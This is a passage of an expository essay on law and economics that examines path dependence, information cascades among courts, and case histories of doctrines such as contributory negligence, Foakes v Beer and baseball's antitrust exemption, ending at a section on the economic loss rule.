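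Zywicki thinks weak precedent was one of the common law's original strengths. He argues that strict stare decisis is fairly recent and made the law more attractive to interest groups. A rule worth $1 million a year to an industry is worth far more if it will last twenty years than if the next court may ignore it. Earlier courts also had overlapping jurisdictions, so a litigant who disliked one court's rules could take the case to another. And because many rules applied only if the parties hadn't agreed otherwise, people could contract around the bad ones. In Zywicki's account, these arrangements pushed judges toward efficient rules whatever their personal preferences, and the law became less efficient as the arrangements disappeared.

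Zywicki acknowledges that he assumes this rise and fall and tries only to explain it. His point about weak precedent is persuasive when applied to interest groups, but weak precedent also gives biased judges more freedom. Competition between courts can also bias the law, because the plaintiff usually decides where to sue after an accident, which gives a court that wants more cases a reason to favor plaintiffs. The law can then drift in one direction, as in Fon and Parisi's model, even if judges as a whole are evenly divided. Competition is a better safeguard in contract law, where the parties can agree on a court before they know which of them will sue.

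## Path dependence, or how early decisions fix later ones

In Gennaioli and Shleifer's dog-bite model, a sensible first ruling can leave the final rule 25 percent more harmful than it needed to be, because later judges have to build on it. Path dependence means that the final rule depends on the order and content of early decisions. Economists usually assume that a market reaches the same outcome whatever happens along the way, so they want evidence before accepting that it is path dependent. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) point out in *Path Dependence* that the burden of proof is reversed in law, because courts openly follow precedent. Anyone who thinks the law tends toward efficiency has to explain why precedent wouldn't get in the way.

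Lock-in is a narrower kind of path dependence, in which a worse rule stays even though a better one is known and available. British drivers keep left because earlier drivers did, which is path dependence, but it isn't lock-in because keeping right would be no better.

### Harmless, regrettable and remediable

Liebowitz and Margolis sort cases of path dependence by the harm they do. A case is harmless if the early choice has lasting effects but no alternative would have been better. It is regrettable if people chose sensibly given what they knew and later learned that another choice would have been better, but switching would now take more than it is worth. It is remediable if switching to a better arrangement would be worthwhile even after counting everything the switch requires, and people still don't switch. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only remediable cases as real inefficiency.

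Suppose an old rule on water rights costs a state's residents $1 million a year more than a newer rule would. At 5 percent interest, ending that loss is worth $20 million. If switching would require $30 million of work on deeds, contracts and insurance policies, the old rule is regrettable but worth keeping. If switching would cost $5 million, courts that keep the old rule are making a mistake. The cost of switching can also grow as people build around the old rule. If it starts at $5 million and rises by $1 million a year, switching stops being worthwhile after fifteen years. Liebowitz and Margolis would still call the error remediable, since someone could have corrected it earlier, but correcting it by then would gain nothing.

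If negligence is the better rule for animal injuries, *Bard* was a remediable mistake, because the alternative was known from the start and dog owners seem to have made few, if any, plans that depended on not being liable for carelessness.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that remediable cases are common in markets. The most famous supposed example is the standard typewriter keyboard, which many writers describe as inferior to a rival layout designed by August Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the evidence for the rival layout's superiority to Dvorak's own writings, and found that he had supervised the Navy study that seemed to confirm it.

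Liebowitz and Margolis also make a general argument, using an example from the economist Brian Arthur. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and technology B only 4, but B gains more from each additional user. With a hundred users, B would be worth 34 to each of them and A only 20. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and everyone ends up with the worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner would pay early users to choose it and recover the money later. Nobody owns a legal rule, though, so nobody can sell a better one. They suggest that lawyers with novel theories may partly fill the owner's role, but they are "less sanguine" about law than about markets.

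### How an early ruling becomes hard to change

*Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, describes three mechanisms drawn from economics, biology and rational choice theory.

The economic mechanism is increasing returns, in which each decision that follows a precedent makes the next court more likely to follow it too. Part of the reason is that judges who use earlier reasoning don't have to work it out again, a point summarized in Sourgens (2016), *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*. Lawyers also keep using a loan clause that judges have interpreted many times, because it is safer than a better-drafted clause that no judge has seen, and judges then keep interpreting it. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, trace increasing returns of this kind to learning and to the advantage of using the same terms as other companies.

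American law against job discrimination relies heavily on private lawsuits for damages. *Procedural Path Dependence* argues that the law has adapted to this reliance, so it favors claims that resemble ordinary injury cases and deals poorly with the more complex causes of unequal opportunity.

The biological mechanism produces long periods of stability and short periods of rapid change, much like the bursts of litigation in Yee's simulation. The rule of *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", long protected American sellers, until courts moved toward a standard of fair dealing in the mid-twentieth century. Even rapid change depends on the past, because judges make new rules out of materials they already have. Evolution likewise keeps the fittest of the existing creatures, which may be far from the fittest possible. Liebowitz and Margolis add that the comparison with biology exaggerates the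 permanence of legal change, since people can revive an abandoned rule, unlike an extinct species.

The remaining mechanism is sequencing, in which the order of the cases determines which rule wins. Suppose three judges must choose a rule for dog bites but compare only two rules in each case. One judge favors owners, another mainly wants careless owners to pay, and the third wants a simple rule that avoids arguments about reasonable care.

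| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors owners | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
| Wants careless owners to pay | Negligence | Strict liability | No liability |
| Wants a simple rule | Strict liability | No liability | Negligence |

Two of the three judges prefer no liability to negligence, two prefer negligence to strict liability, and two prefer strict liability to no liability. If the first case compares no liability with negligence, no liability wins, then loses to strict liability in the next case. If the first case compares negligence with strict liability, the court ends up with no liability. If it compares strict liability with no liability, the court ends up with negligence. If the judges return to rules they have rejected, the law cycles through the three rules. If stare decisis stops them from doing so, the law settles after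 two cases, but the result is still arbitrary because it depends on the order of the cases.

Litigants who understand path dependence can choose the order in which they bring cases. Hathaway's example is the NAACP's campaign against *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed racial segregation on the theory that separate facilities could be equal. In the 1930s the NAACP's lawyers began with graduate and professional schools, where the Southern states were most vulnerable. According to Oyez, an archive of the Supreme Court's work, a series of victories there led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in public schools in 1954. If the lawyers had started with elementary schools, the Court might well have reaffirmed *Plessy*. These were constitutional cases, but litigants can use the same tactic wherever courts follow precedent.

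More often nobody chooses the order of cases, and the chance facts of an early case shape the rule. Shahshahani's *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* models a court that may distort the law to avoid a hardship the existing doctrine ignores. The distortion is more likely when the case is important or its facts are close to the legal line.

### Courts that follow one another

A court can help entrench a wrong rule even when no precedent binds it. Ohio courts don't have to follow Texas courts, but they read Texas opinions. This can lead to an information cascade, in which each court follows the earlier ones and sets aside its own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the standard model, which Bikhchandani and Hirshleifer helped introduce in 1992.

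Suppose state courts decide in turn between two rules, X and Y, which are equally likely at the start to be the better one. Each court has its own evidence, which points to the better rule 70 percent of the time, independently of the other courts' evidence. It sees the earlier rulings but not the evidence behind them, and flips a coin if the two rules look equally good.

1. The first court follows its own evidence and is right 70 percent of the time.
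2. The second court can work out the first court's evidence from its ruling. If its own evidence agrees, it rules the same way. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel and it flips a coin. Both courts are therefore right 59.5 percent of the time and both wrong 19.5 percent of the time, and they split the other 21 percent.
3. If both chose X, the third court thinks X is 75 percent likely to be better. Contrary evidence of its own would only lower that to 57 percent, so it chooses X regardless.
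4. The fourth court knows that the third would have chosen X regardless and learns nothing from that ruling. It is in the same position as the third court, as is every court after it.
5. If the first two courts split, their rulings cancel and the third court starts afresh.

The courts therefore end up on the wrong rule in 19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or about 25 percent, of such sequences. In general, if each court's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that they settle on the right rule is

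p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

Reading the earlier opinions raises a late court's chance of being right only from 70 to 75 percent. Even when fifty courts agree, their agreement is based on the evidence of about two. The order of the evidence can also decide the result. If the first two courts have evidence for X and the next two have evidence for Y, all four choose X, but if the order is reversed, all four choose Y.

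The error rate depends on what a court does when the two rules look equally good. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) analyzes the case where the court follows its own evidence, which leads to fewer mistakes because every early ruling then contains real information. If the court follows the earlier court, as a judge with ordinary respect for precedent might, every later court ends up following the first ruling.

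| How the courts decide | Chance of settling on the wrong rule |
|---|---|
| In turn, following their own evidence in a tie | 15.5% |
| In turn, flipping a coin in a tie | 24.7% |
| In turn, following the earlier court in a tie | 30% |
| Majority of 3 courts that can't see one another | 21.6% |
| Majority of 51 courts that can't see one another | 0.14% |

A well-respected court can increase errors by ruling first. If the first court's evidence is right 71 percent of the time and everyone knows it, the second court defers to it, and so do all the others. They are wrong 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the courts had equally accurate evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from deferring to senior ones.

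The legal scholar Eric Talley objected that cascades require very restrictive conditions, partly because judges write opinions. If every opinion disclosed all of the court's evidence, later courts could combine it and would almost certainly arrive at the right rule eventually. The objection is good where courts explain their reasoning fully, but it is weaker once a cascade has begun, because a judge with private doubts can cite the unanimous authorities and leave the doubts out.

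Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, apply the idea to federal appeals courts, each of which has private information about how the Supreme Court would read the law. In their example, six of these courts upheld a law's basic provision before the Supreme Court struck it down. The example fits the model but doesn't prove that any of the six set aside its own view, because they may all have read the law the same way independently. In this model, a wrong decision is one the Supreme Court would reject, and such a decision may still be efficient.

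Cascades should be easy to break, since so little evidence supports them. Even after fifty rulings for X, one new published piece of evidence for Y, as good as a single court's, would lead the next court to rely on its own evidence again. Daughety and Reinganum argue that this seldom happens, because the Supreme Court rarely reviews a question on which the lower courts agree. A cascade produces that agreement, so it makes review less likely.

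Judges who decide independently of earlier courts help prevent mistakes from persisting. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) models a sequence of decision-makers, some of whom act only on their own evidence. If these independent decision-makers are common at first and become steadily rarer at the right rate, the chance of error falls toward zero as the sequence gets longer. But there are only fifty states, so the sequence of state courts may be too short to eliminate error.

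### What path dependence does to the efficiency claim

The legal scholar Mark Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, accepts that selection eliminates very inefficient institutions but argues that it leaves a range of tolerable ones. He argues that which one survives depends partly on accidental starting conditions and on old problems that may no longer matter. Rubin's model suggests why such a range would exist, since a slightly inefficient rule is hardly worth a lawsuit.

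If Roe is right, few surviving doctrines will be very bad. Posner found few that were and took this as a sign that the law was largely efficient, but he would have found much the same if courts had kept the first tolerable rule they reached. Roe's argument therefore counts against the claims that the law reaches the same rule from any starting point and that it reaches the best one. It is compatible with the weaker claim that the law improves on average, since removing the worst rules is an improvement.

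Gillette (2000) argues in *The Path Dependence of the Law* that precedent, along with its usual benefits, makes courts slower to adapt and arguably slower to notice that they need to. A judge who finds nothing new in a case doesn't have to justify the rule again, so a bad rule can last without anyone deciding to keep it.

Gillette develops this through the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who complained in 1897 of tradition that "overrides rational policy". Taken at full strength, the complaint means that doctrine freezes once courts adopt it, but Holmes sometimes relied on tradition in his own rulings, and Gillette reads him as weighing its harms against its benefits. On that view, whether courts follow precedent too much depends on how easily they can tell bad precedents from good ones. In the cascade model they can't, because a long line of wrong rulings looks the same as a long line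 of right ones.

### When an old rule is worth keeping

Defenders of precedent can reply that keeping a rule may be efficient because people have relied on it, as in the water rights example. This argument is strong for contracts and for land, where Mansfield himself accepted it. It is weaker for accidents, which people don't plan, although insurers set their prices by the rules.

Sourgens, who defends path dependence, thinks reliance alone can't justify it, because the practices people rely on may themselves be wrong. Southern states had organized whole school systems around *Plessy*, and the expense of reorganizing them was a poor reason to keep the decision. Sourgens argues instead that gradual change is sustainable and in time extends the law's protection to people it had excluded, though this argument doesn't establish how long that takes.

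Kozel (2013) proposes that courts pay less attention to who relied on a precedent and more to how much changing it would disrupt society in the future. This is closer to Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because money people have already spent doesn't count unless the change would make them spend more. A court can reduce the disruption by applying the new rule only to future conduct.

Binding precedent may also make the first decision better, because a judge whose ruling will govern later cases has more reason to investigate. If this raised the first court's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent and every later court deferred to it, the law would be wrong 20 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

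### What can break the path

A legislature can replace a precedent without explaining how the new rule fits the old ones. Some evidence also suggests that legislatures don't simply copy whichever rule came first. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a study by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein of state statutes on limited liability companies, a form of business that protects its owners from the firm's debts. The states tended strongly toward uniform provisions, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. This is encouraging about statutes, but it doesn't show whether legislatures actually correct the courts.

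Decisions from other jurisdictions can help if their courts reached them independently. Suppose two countries each go through the cascade described above without reading the other's opinions. They settle on different rules about 37 percent of the time, so both can see that one of them is wrong. When they settle on the same rule, it is the right one about 90 percent of the time. Agreement between the two countries is better evidence than agreement among fifty courts within one of them, which is right 75 percent of the time.

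New technology can make an old precedent hard to apply credibly. American courts could once treat a phone that police found on a suspect as a container, like a bag or a cigarette packet. By 2014, phones held so much private information that the Supreme Court rejected the comparison and generally required a warrant to search one.

Hathaway recommends that courts consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. This would help with binding precedents but would do little about cascades, in which courts follow one another even though they are free to disagree. In a cascade, judges would do more good by saying what they conclude from their own evidence before citing other courts.

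How much any of this can achieve also depends on how many other parts of the law rely on the rule, which Bell calls embeddedness in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*. Railways are a physical example. According to EH.net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, none of the early nineteenth-century equipment built to the standard gauge is still in use, yet the gauge survives. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still there. A rule of land law is similarly hard to replace when deeds, wills and taxes all depend on it. Few other rules depended on *Bard*, so New York's judges could replace it with a single opinion.

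## Rules that outlasted their reasons, and how they ended

*Bard* lasted nineteen years after a dissenting judge explained what was wrong with it, which is not long for a rule that judges have criticized. Of the five doctrines below, the shortest-lived lasted 74 years and the oldest has lasted more than four centuries. Judges have ended two, and the other three are still in force somewhere. One of those three interprets a statute, so it isn't strictly common law.

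### The coach driver and the carmaker

In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a contractor had agreed with the British postmaster-general to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down and overturned, injuring the driver. An English court held that the driver couldn't sue the contractor for carelessness because he wasn't a party to the contract. Lord Abinger feared that otherwise every passenger and passerby could sue too, with "the most absurd and outrageous consequences". American courts took this to mean that a careless manufacturer was liable only to its direct buyer. Anyone else injured while using the product bore the loss, and as more goods were sold through dealers, that came to include almost every user.

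New York's highest court made an exception in 1852, in *Thomas v. Winchester*. A medicine dealer had labeled a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, as extract of dandelion. A druggist bought it and used it in a prescription, which poisoned the patient. The court made the dealer pay because a mislabeled poison puts life in imminent danger. But it added that someone hurt by a badly built wagon they had hired still couldn't sue the builder.

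The court at first kept the exception narrow, refusing to apply it to part of a circular saw and to a steam boiler that exploded. Then it allowed claims over a 90-foot scaffold, bottles of aerated water and a restaurant's coffee urn, though none of these is designed to cause harm. Cardozo (1916) completed this expansion in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and a wheel made of defective wood collapsed and threw him out. Cardozo held that a maker must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it. He pointed out that Buick claimed to owe a duty only to the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car.

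This is close to what Lord Mansfield had in mind. Injured people kept bringing new facts to court, judges had to explain each exception, and the principle behind the exceptions eventually replaced the rule. The new rule is probably also efficient, because a factory can inspect a wheel much more cheaply than a driver can.

The law moved less smoothly than Cardozo's account suggests. In the precedent he relied on, the court had said that a wagon builder would not be liable, and Cardozo dealt with this by remarking that some of the precedent's illustrations "might be rejected to-day". Chief Judge Bartlett, the only dissenter, argued that a weak wheel on a car going eight miles an hour was no more dangerous than one on a carriage. He thought the court was abandoning a settled rule that only the legislature should change. He was probably right about the precedents. A federal appeals court had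 ruled for a carmaker on very similar facts a year earlier, and did not change its position until 1919. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted a similar rule in 1932, in a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. *MacPherson* is still the foundation of the American law. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) quotes a textbook that credits Cardozo with having "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases", privity being the relation between parties to the same contract.

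### Losing everything for a small mistake

In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), a man repairing his house had left a pole across the road. Butterfield came out of an inn at dusk, rode off fast and hit it. An English court held that he could recover nothing, because he would have seen the pole if he had been careful. Under this rule, called contributory negligence, a victim whose own carelessness played any part in the accident loses the whole claim.

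The alternative is comparative negligence, which divides the loss according to fault. A victim who loses $100,000 and is 10 percent to blame gets $90,000 instead of nothing. Under the "pure" form, a victim who is 60 percent to blame still gets $40,000. Under "modified" forms, a victim whose share of the blame is too large, often over half, gets nothing.

Maryland's highest court adopted contributory negligence in 1847. American judges of the period disliked helping people who were partly responsible for their own injuries, and worried that sympathetic juries would ruin the railroads. The Maryland court softened the rule in 1868 by letting careless victims recover if the defendant had a last clear chance to avoid the accident, and again in the 1970s by exempting children under five. New York's exceptions had led to a better rule, but Maryland's didn't, because each one only moved the whole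 loss from one side to the other, and adding more exceptions of that kind would never divide the loss between them.

England abolished the contributory negligence rule by statute in 1945. By 1983, 39 American states had replaced it, 31 by statute and eight by judicial decision. Maryland's highest court considered replacing it that year but declined.

Maryland's highest court reconsidered its contributory negligence rule after James Coleman, a 20-year-old volunteer soccer coach, jumped up and grabbed the crossbar of an unanchored goal, which fell and fractured his face. A jury found that the soccer association's negligence had caused his injuries but that his own had contributed, so under the rule he got nothing. Eldridge (2013), in *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia*, wrote for a majority of five that the court could change the rule but shouldn't. Maryland's legislature had considered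 21 bills to change it between 1966 and 1982 and at least ten more since 1996, and had passed none. The majority treated this as strong evidence that the legislature wanted to keep the rule.

In his dissent, Judge Harrell called contributory negligence a dinosaur that "roams yet the landscape of Maryland". By then 46 states had adopted comparative negligence and none had gone back. He also showed that the court had not always waited for the legislature. In four cases between 1952 and 1968 it told spouses who wanted to sue each other to ask the legislature, but in 1983 it changed that rule itself. The court explained that the legislature had never rejected a bill on suits between spouses. By that reasoning, reformers who ask the legislature for a change and fail will find it harder to persuade the court.

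Leaving the matter to the legislature doesn't usually preserve the rule for good. Harrell cited a 1996 count of twelve states whose courts had declined to act for this reason. Ten of those states had since adopted comparative negligence. In Illinois and Missouri, the courts eventually adopted it themselves. Alabama's court also reconsidered the question in 1993 but kept the old rule "for various reasons" that it didn't list.

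Contributory negligence is more clearly harsh than inefficient. The economist John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that it can give both sides the right incentives if courts make no mistakes. Careless victims forfeit their claims, so victims take care. Potential defendants who expect this take care too, because they would have to pay for any accident their own carelessness caused. Replying to a version of this argument, Harrell said that people don't think about lawsuits when they are about to get hurt, and that the rule lets careless defendants off. If he is right about how victims behave, the rule is inefficient as well as harsh. If he is wrong, Maryland's experience is evidence that an unfair rule can survive, which is consistent with the economists' models.

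The rule survives in Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina, Alabama and the District of Columbia, although the District has relaxed it for pedestrians and cyclists hit by cars. A Maryland bill would have made a similar change. Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Civil Actions* (2026), an official estimate of the bill's cost, warned of significantly higher payments by the state and local governments, which are often defendants. The state treasurer's office thought such accidents might account for up to a tenth of injury claims against the state. The court is waiting for the legislature to act, but the legislature therefore has a financial interest in keeping the old rule.

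Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) also lists a national insurers' association, the state chamber of commerce and the league of Maryland's towns as opponents of the bill, although the city of Rockville supported it. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce argued that a change would raise insurance premiums, and that competitors such as Virginia still had the old rule. Businesses in Virginia can use Maryland's rule to make the same argument against changing their own. On March 19, 2026, a House committee sent the bill for further study, according to Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026).

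### Why a hawk can settle a debt and most of the money can't

English courts generally enforce a promise only if the person receiving it gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. In *Pinnel's Case* (1602), Cole owed Pinnel £8 10s and said that Pinnel had accepted £5 2s 2d, paid early, to settle the whole debt. According to Coke's report, the judges thought that paying part of a debt on the due date couldn't discharge the rest, because the debtor gave nothing that he didn't already owe. But a horse, a hawk or a robe could settle the debt, since the creditor might prefer it to the money. Early payment would have been enough too, and Cole lost only because his lawyers had pleaded it wrongly, so the court didn't need the rule about payment on the due date to decide the case.

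In *Foakes v Beer* (1884), the House of Lords made binding the rule that a creditor who agrees to accept part of a debt as full payment, and gets nothing else in return, can still sue for the rest. John Foakes owed Julia Beer about £2,090 under a court judgment. She agreed in writing to take no further action if he paid in installments, and he did. She then sued for the interest and won. Lord Blackburn had prepared a dissent, arguing that people in business know every day that prompt payment of part of a debt can be worth more to them than insisting on all of it, but he gave way when he couldn't persuade his colleagues.

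The rule mostly hurts debtors who believe that a creditor's promise to accept less has settled the debt. It also hurts creditors, who would recover more from a struggling debtor if they could make a binding offer. But it has protected some creditors from pressure. In 1965 the Court of Appeal heard the case of a small building firm, close to bankruptcy, whose customer owed it £482 and had offered £300 or nothing. The firm took the £300, and the rule allowed it to sue for the rest. Courts can now set aside agreements made under that kind of pressure, so they no longer need the rule to protect such creditors.

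An official law reform committee recommended abolishing the *Foakes* rule in 1937, but Parliament did nothing. Judges have worked around it. Since 1947 they have sometimes held creditors to a promise that a debtor relied on, when going back on it would be unfair. In 1989 the Court of Appeal decided that a practical benefit, such as getting work finished on time, is enough to support a promise to pay more than a contract requires. A few years later it refused to extend this reasoning to a promise to accept less, because it was bound by *Foakes*.

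The rule came before the Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, in *MWB v Rock* (2018). A company had fallen more than £12,000 behind on fees for its London offices and said that the operator had agreed by telephone to a new payment schedule. The operator won because the contract allowed changes only in writing. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether the new schedule lacked consideration, and *Foakes* remains the law in England. Lord Sumption wrote that *Foakes* was "probably ripe for re-examination", but that a larger panel should do this in a case whose outcome depended on it.

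That case may take a long time to arrive. Overruling *Foakes* would mostly benefit people who can't pay their debts, and an appeal to the Supreme Court is expensive. Parties with good legal advice don't need to appeal, because they can put the agreement in a deed or add a token item to the payment. As Landes and Posner argued, a bad rule does little harm where people can contract around it, and for the same reason few of them will pay to get rid of it. In British India, a statute removed the rule in 1872, twelve years before the House of Lords confirmed it.

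### A husband's immunity

Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice, wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying him she had given consent "which she cannot retract". He cited no decision. His book came out in 1736, sixty years after his death, and English lawyers treated the statement as law until 1991.

The rule harmed wives, who had almost no means of challenging it. Prosecutors had little reason to charge something that, according to the standard authority, was not a crime, and until 1962 a wife could not sue her husband for injuring her either. None of the models of selective litigation apply to a rule like this, because the people it harmed couldn't bring the cases.

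Some judges questioned Hale's statement in 1888, in a case about another offense. In 1949 a trial judge allowed a prosecution where a court had already ordered that the wife need no longer live with her husband, and later judges added similar exceptions. But in 1954 a judge refused to make one for a wife who had left and asked for a divorce.

In *R v R* (1991), a wife had moved back to her parents' house, and her husband forced his way in and tried to rape her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction and called a husband's immunity for raping his wife "a common law fiction which has become anachronistic and offensive". The House of Lords agreed unanimously. Scottish judges had reached the same result in 1989. The English courts ruled while the Law Commission, England's official law reform body, was still studying the question. Parliament confirmed the change in a 1994 statute.

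Bentham's complaint about dog law applies fully here, since the husband went to prison for something that Hale's rule had permitted. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his challenge in 1995, partly because the growing list of exceptions had made the change foreseeable. Exceptions can thus warn people that a rule may soon be abolished, as well as weaken it.

The decision supports the older argument about judges' reasoning slightly better than the economists' argument about lawsuits. The Lords relied on how far the status of married women had changed since Hale's time, and much of that change had come from political campaigns and acts of Parliament. The old cases did not contain the principle that marriage was a partnership of equals. Judges elsewhere could not always do what the Lords did. India's penal code of 1860 contained a version of the immunity, and the code that replaced it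 in 2023 kept one, so an Indian court would have to strike down a statute, while an English court only had to abandon a legal fiction.

### Baseball's exemption

The Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids businesses to restrain competition in interstate commerce. In 1922 the Supreme Court decided in *Federal Baseball* that the Act didn't cover professional baseball, because a game was a local exhibition and the teams' travel between states was incidental. American judges generally follow a precedent more strictly when it interprets a statute, since the legislature can amend the text, so this example probably exaggerates how hard it is to remove a common-law rule.

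Baseball's antitrust exemption mostly hurt the players. Under the reserve system, the club that first signed a player controlled him for the rest of his career and could trade him without his consent. Courts soon defined interstate commerce much more broadly, but when a player challenged the exemption in 1953, the Supreme Court left the matter to Congress. It then refused to give the same exemption to theaters, boxing or football. In the 1957 football case, it said that if baseball were a new question, "we would have no doubts" about applying antitrust law.

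In October 1969 the St. Louis Cardinals traded their outfielder Curt Flood to Philadelphia. He refused to go, gave up a $100,000 salary and sued with the support of the players' union. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to three. Blackmun (1972), in *Flood v. Kuhn*, admitted for the majority that baseball was a business in interstate commerce and that its antitrust exemption was "an exception and an anomaly". The majority kept the exemption because the owners had built up their business relying on it, and because more than 50 bills had been introduced in Congress since 1953 without any of them ending it. Chief Justice Burger voted with the majority despite "grave reservations" about the 1953 decision upholding the exemption.

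Justice Douglas had joined that decision and now wrote that he had "lived to regret it". Justice Marshall answered both of the majority's arguments. He argued that the Court could protect the owners' reliance by applying the new rule only from then on, and that Congress's silence meant little because the Court had helped to produce it. By treating baseball differently from every other sport, he reasoned, the Court had left about 600 major league players to lobby without the help of other athletes.

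A 1975 arbitration gave major league players the right to change clubs, and in 1998 Congress applied the antitrust laws to their employment. The rest of baseball's antitrust exemption remains. Four minor league teams that Major League Baseball had cut off sued to end it, expecting to lose in the lower courts and win in the Supreme Court. Chaljub (2025) reports that the league settled with them in 2023, probably because it also feared they would win there. Galanter described this strategy, in which a repeat player pays to settle a case that could set a precedent against it.

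A federal appeals court has since extended baseball's antitrust exemption to a league in Puerto Rico (*First Circuit Applies Baseball's Antitrust Exemption to League Outside MLB*, 2026). Senators Mike Lee and Cory Booker, one from each party, supported the losing side's request for Supreme Court review (*Brief of Amici Curiae Senators Mike Lee and Cory Booker*, 2025), but the Court denied it on March 2, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Cangrejeros de Santurce v. Liga de Béisbol*). On November 19, Senator Dick Durbin introduced another bill to repeal the exemption (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin Introduces Legislation To Repeal MLB's 100-Year-Old Antitrust Exemption*, 2026).

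### Who could sue, who had relied, and who waited

| Rule | In force | Could the injured sue? | Had others relied on the rule? | Did courts defer to a legislature that didn't act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' immunity | 1842–1916 in New York | Yes, and exceptions let some win | Not noticeably | No |
| Contributory negligence | Since 1809; now four states and D.C. | Yes, but any fault lost the case | Insurers, in setting prices | Yes, in Maryland |
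| Part payment of a debt | Since 1602; still law in England | Yes, but seldom worth the expense | Some creditors | Not openly |
| Marital rape exemption | 1736–1991 in England | No | Not in a way courts would protect | Not in 1991 |
| Baseball's exemption | Since 1922; narrowed in 1998 | Yes, at great personal cost | Yes, the owners | Yes |

If selective litigation were the main force, the first of these questions, whether a rule's victims could sue, should matter most, but it doesn't separate the rules that ended from those that survived. Baseball players and careless accident victims sued without success, while the rule that kept its victims almost entirely out of court is gone. Being able to sue helped most in *MacPherson*, where victims could win something before the rule ended.

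Reliance explains the pattern a little better. Judges ended the two rules that people had the weakest claim to rely on, though the Maryland court kept contributory negligence mainly out of deference to the legislature.

The last question fits best, since the courts that ended a rule were unwilling to wait for a legislature, but it may not be the cause. A court that wants to keep a rule can always point to the legislature. Maryland's court did so in 1983 with a rule affecting accident victims, shortly before it stopped doing so with one affecting spouses. One can also reasonably defend deference on the ground that elected representatives should choose among the several versions of comparative negligence. But deference works badly when the legislature has its own reasons for doing nothing, or when each takes the other's inaction as approval.

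Five chosen examples cannot show how common either pattern is. These doctrines are famous largely because they lasted a long time or ended dramatically. A list like this leaves out bad rules that courts quietly corrected after a few years, and bad rules that nobody has yet recognized as bad.

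## What the records of decided cases show

Tracking every appeals decision on one rule over time is a better test than listing famous doctrines. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, did this for disputes in the American building industry. Two of them had a stake in the answer, since Posner had started the argument that the common law is efficient and Shleifer had developed the Cardozo theorem with another economist.

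### Leaky windows and the economic loss rule

Suppose a builder carelessly installs windows that let in the rain, and the homeowner has to pay someone to refit them. Under the economic loss rule, the owner can sue the builder for that money in contract but not in tort, because nobody was hurt and nothing else was damaged. If the rain also ruins the furniture, a tort claim becomes possible. The Supreme Court of California stated the modern rule in 1965, in a case about a truck with bad brakes that overturned without hurting anyone. State courts began applying it to building disputes in the 1970s.

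The argument for the rule is that people who can make a contract know their business better than a judge does. An owner who worries about leaks can ask for a warranty and pay for it, and a court that allows a tort claim anyway rewrites the bargain. In all but 11 of the disputes that Niblett and colleagues studied, the plaintiff had a contract with the defendant or could have had one. But the rule leaves some victims of careless work with nothing. In 1965 a New Jersey court rejected it for a man whose new carpet had a defect that nobody could fix. The dealer had gone out of business, so its warranty was worthless.

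Nearly all courts accept some exceptions to the rule, which Niblett and colleagues call generally recognized. An owner can sue a builder who lied to get the contract, or one whose bad work damaged other property. An architect owes a duty of care to the general contractor, so the two don't have to sign a separate contract, and some statutes impose other duties. Niblett and colleagues call other exceptions idiosyncratic because most courts reject them. Examples are a duty that builders owe to homeowners whatever the contract says, and an exemption for anyone who has no contract claim. For each decision they labeled idiosyncratic, a court had applied the rule in a similar case.

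To test for efficiency, they had to specify which rule was efficient, and they considered three answers. On the strict view, the efficient rule has no exceptions, so if the law converges on efficiency, exceptions of every kind should become rarer. On the middle view, the efficient rule includes the generally recognized exceptions, and only the idiosyncratic ones should disappear. On the broad view, the efficient result depends on the facts of each case, including facts that judges know and no researcher can see.

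They searched a legal database for state appeals decided by the end of 2005 and read the results, the oldest of which dated from the 1970s. After discarding irrelevant cases and separating claims against different defendants, they had 461 decisions. For each one, they recorded which rule the court stated rather than which side won. This avoids the problem Priest and Klein identified, that plaintiffs win about half of tried cases whatever the rule is.

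| What the court did | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Share with a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% | 12% |
| Made a generally recognized exception | 114 | 25% | 9% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% | 19% |

### Twenty-five years of convergence, then ten of the opposite

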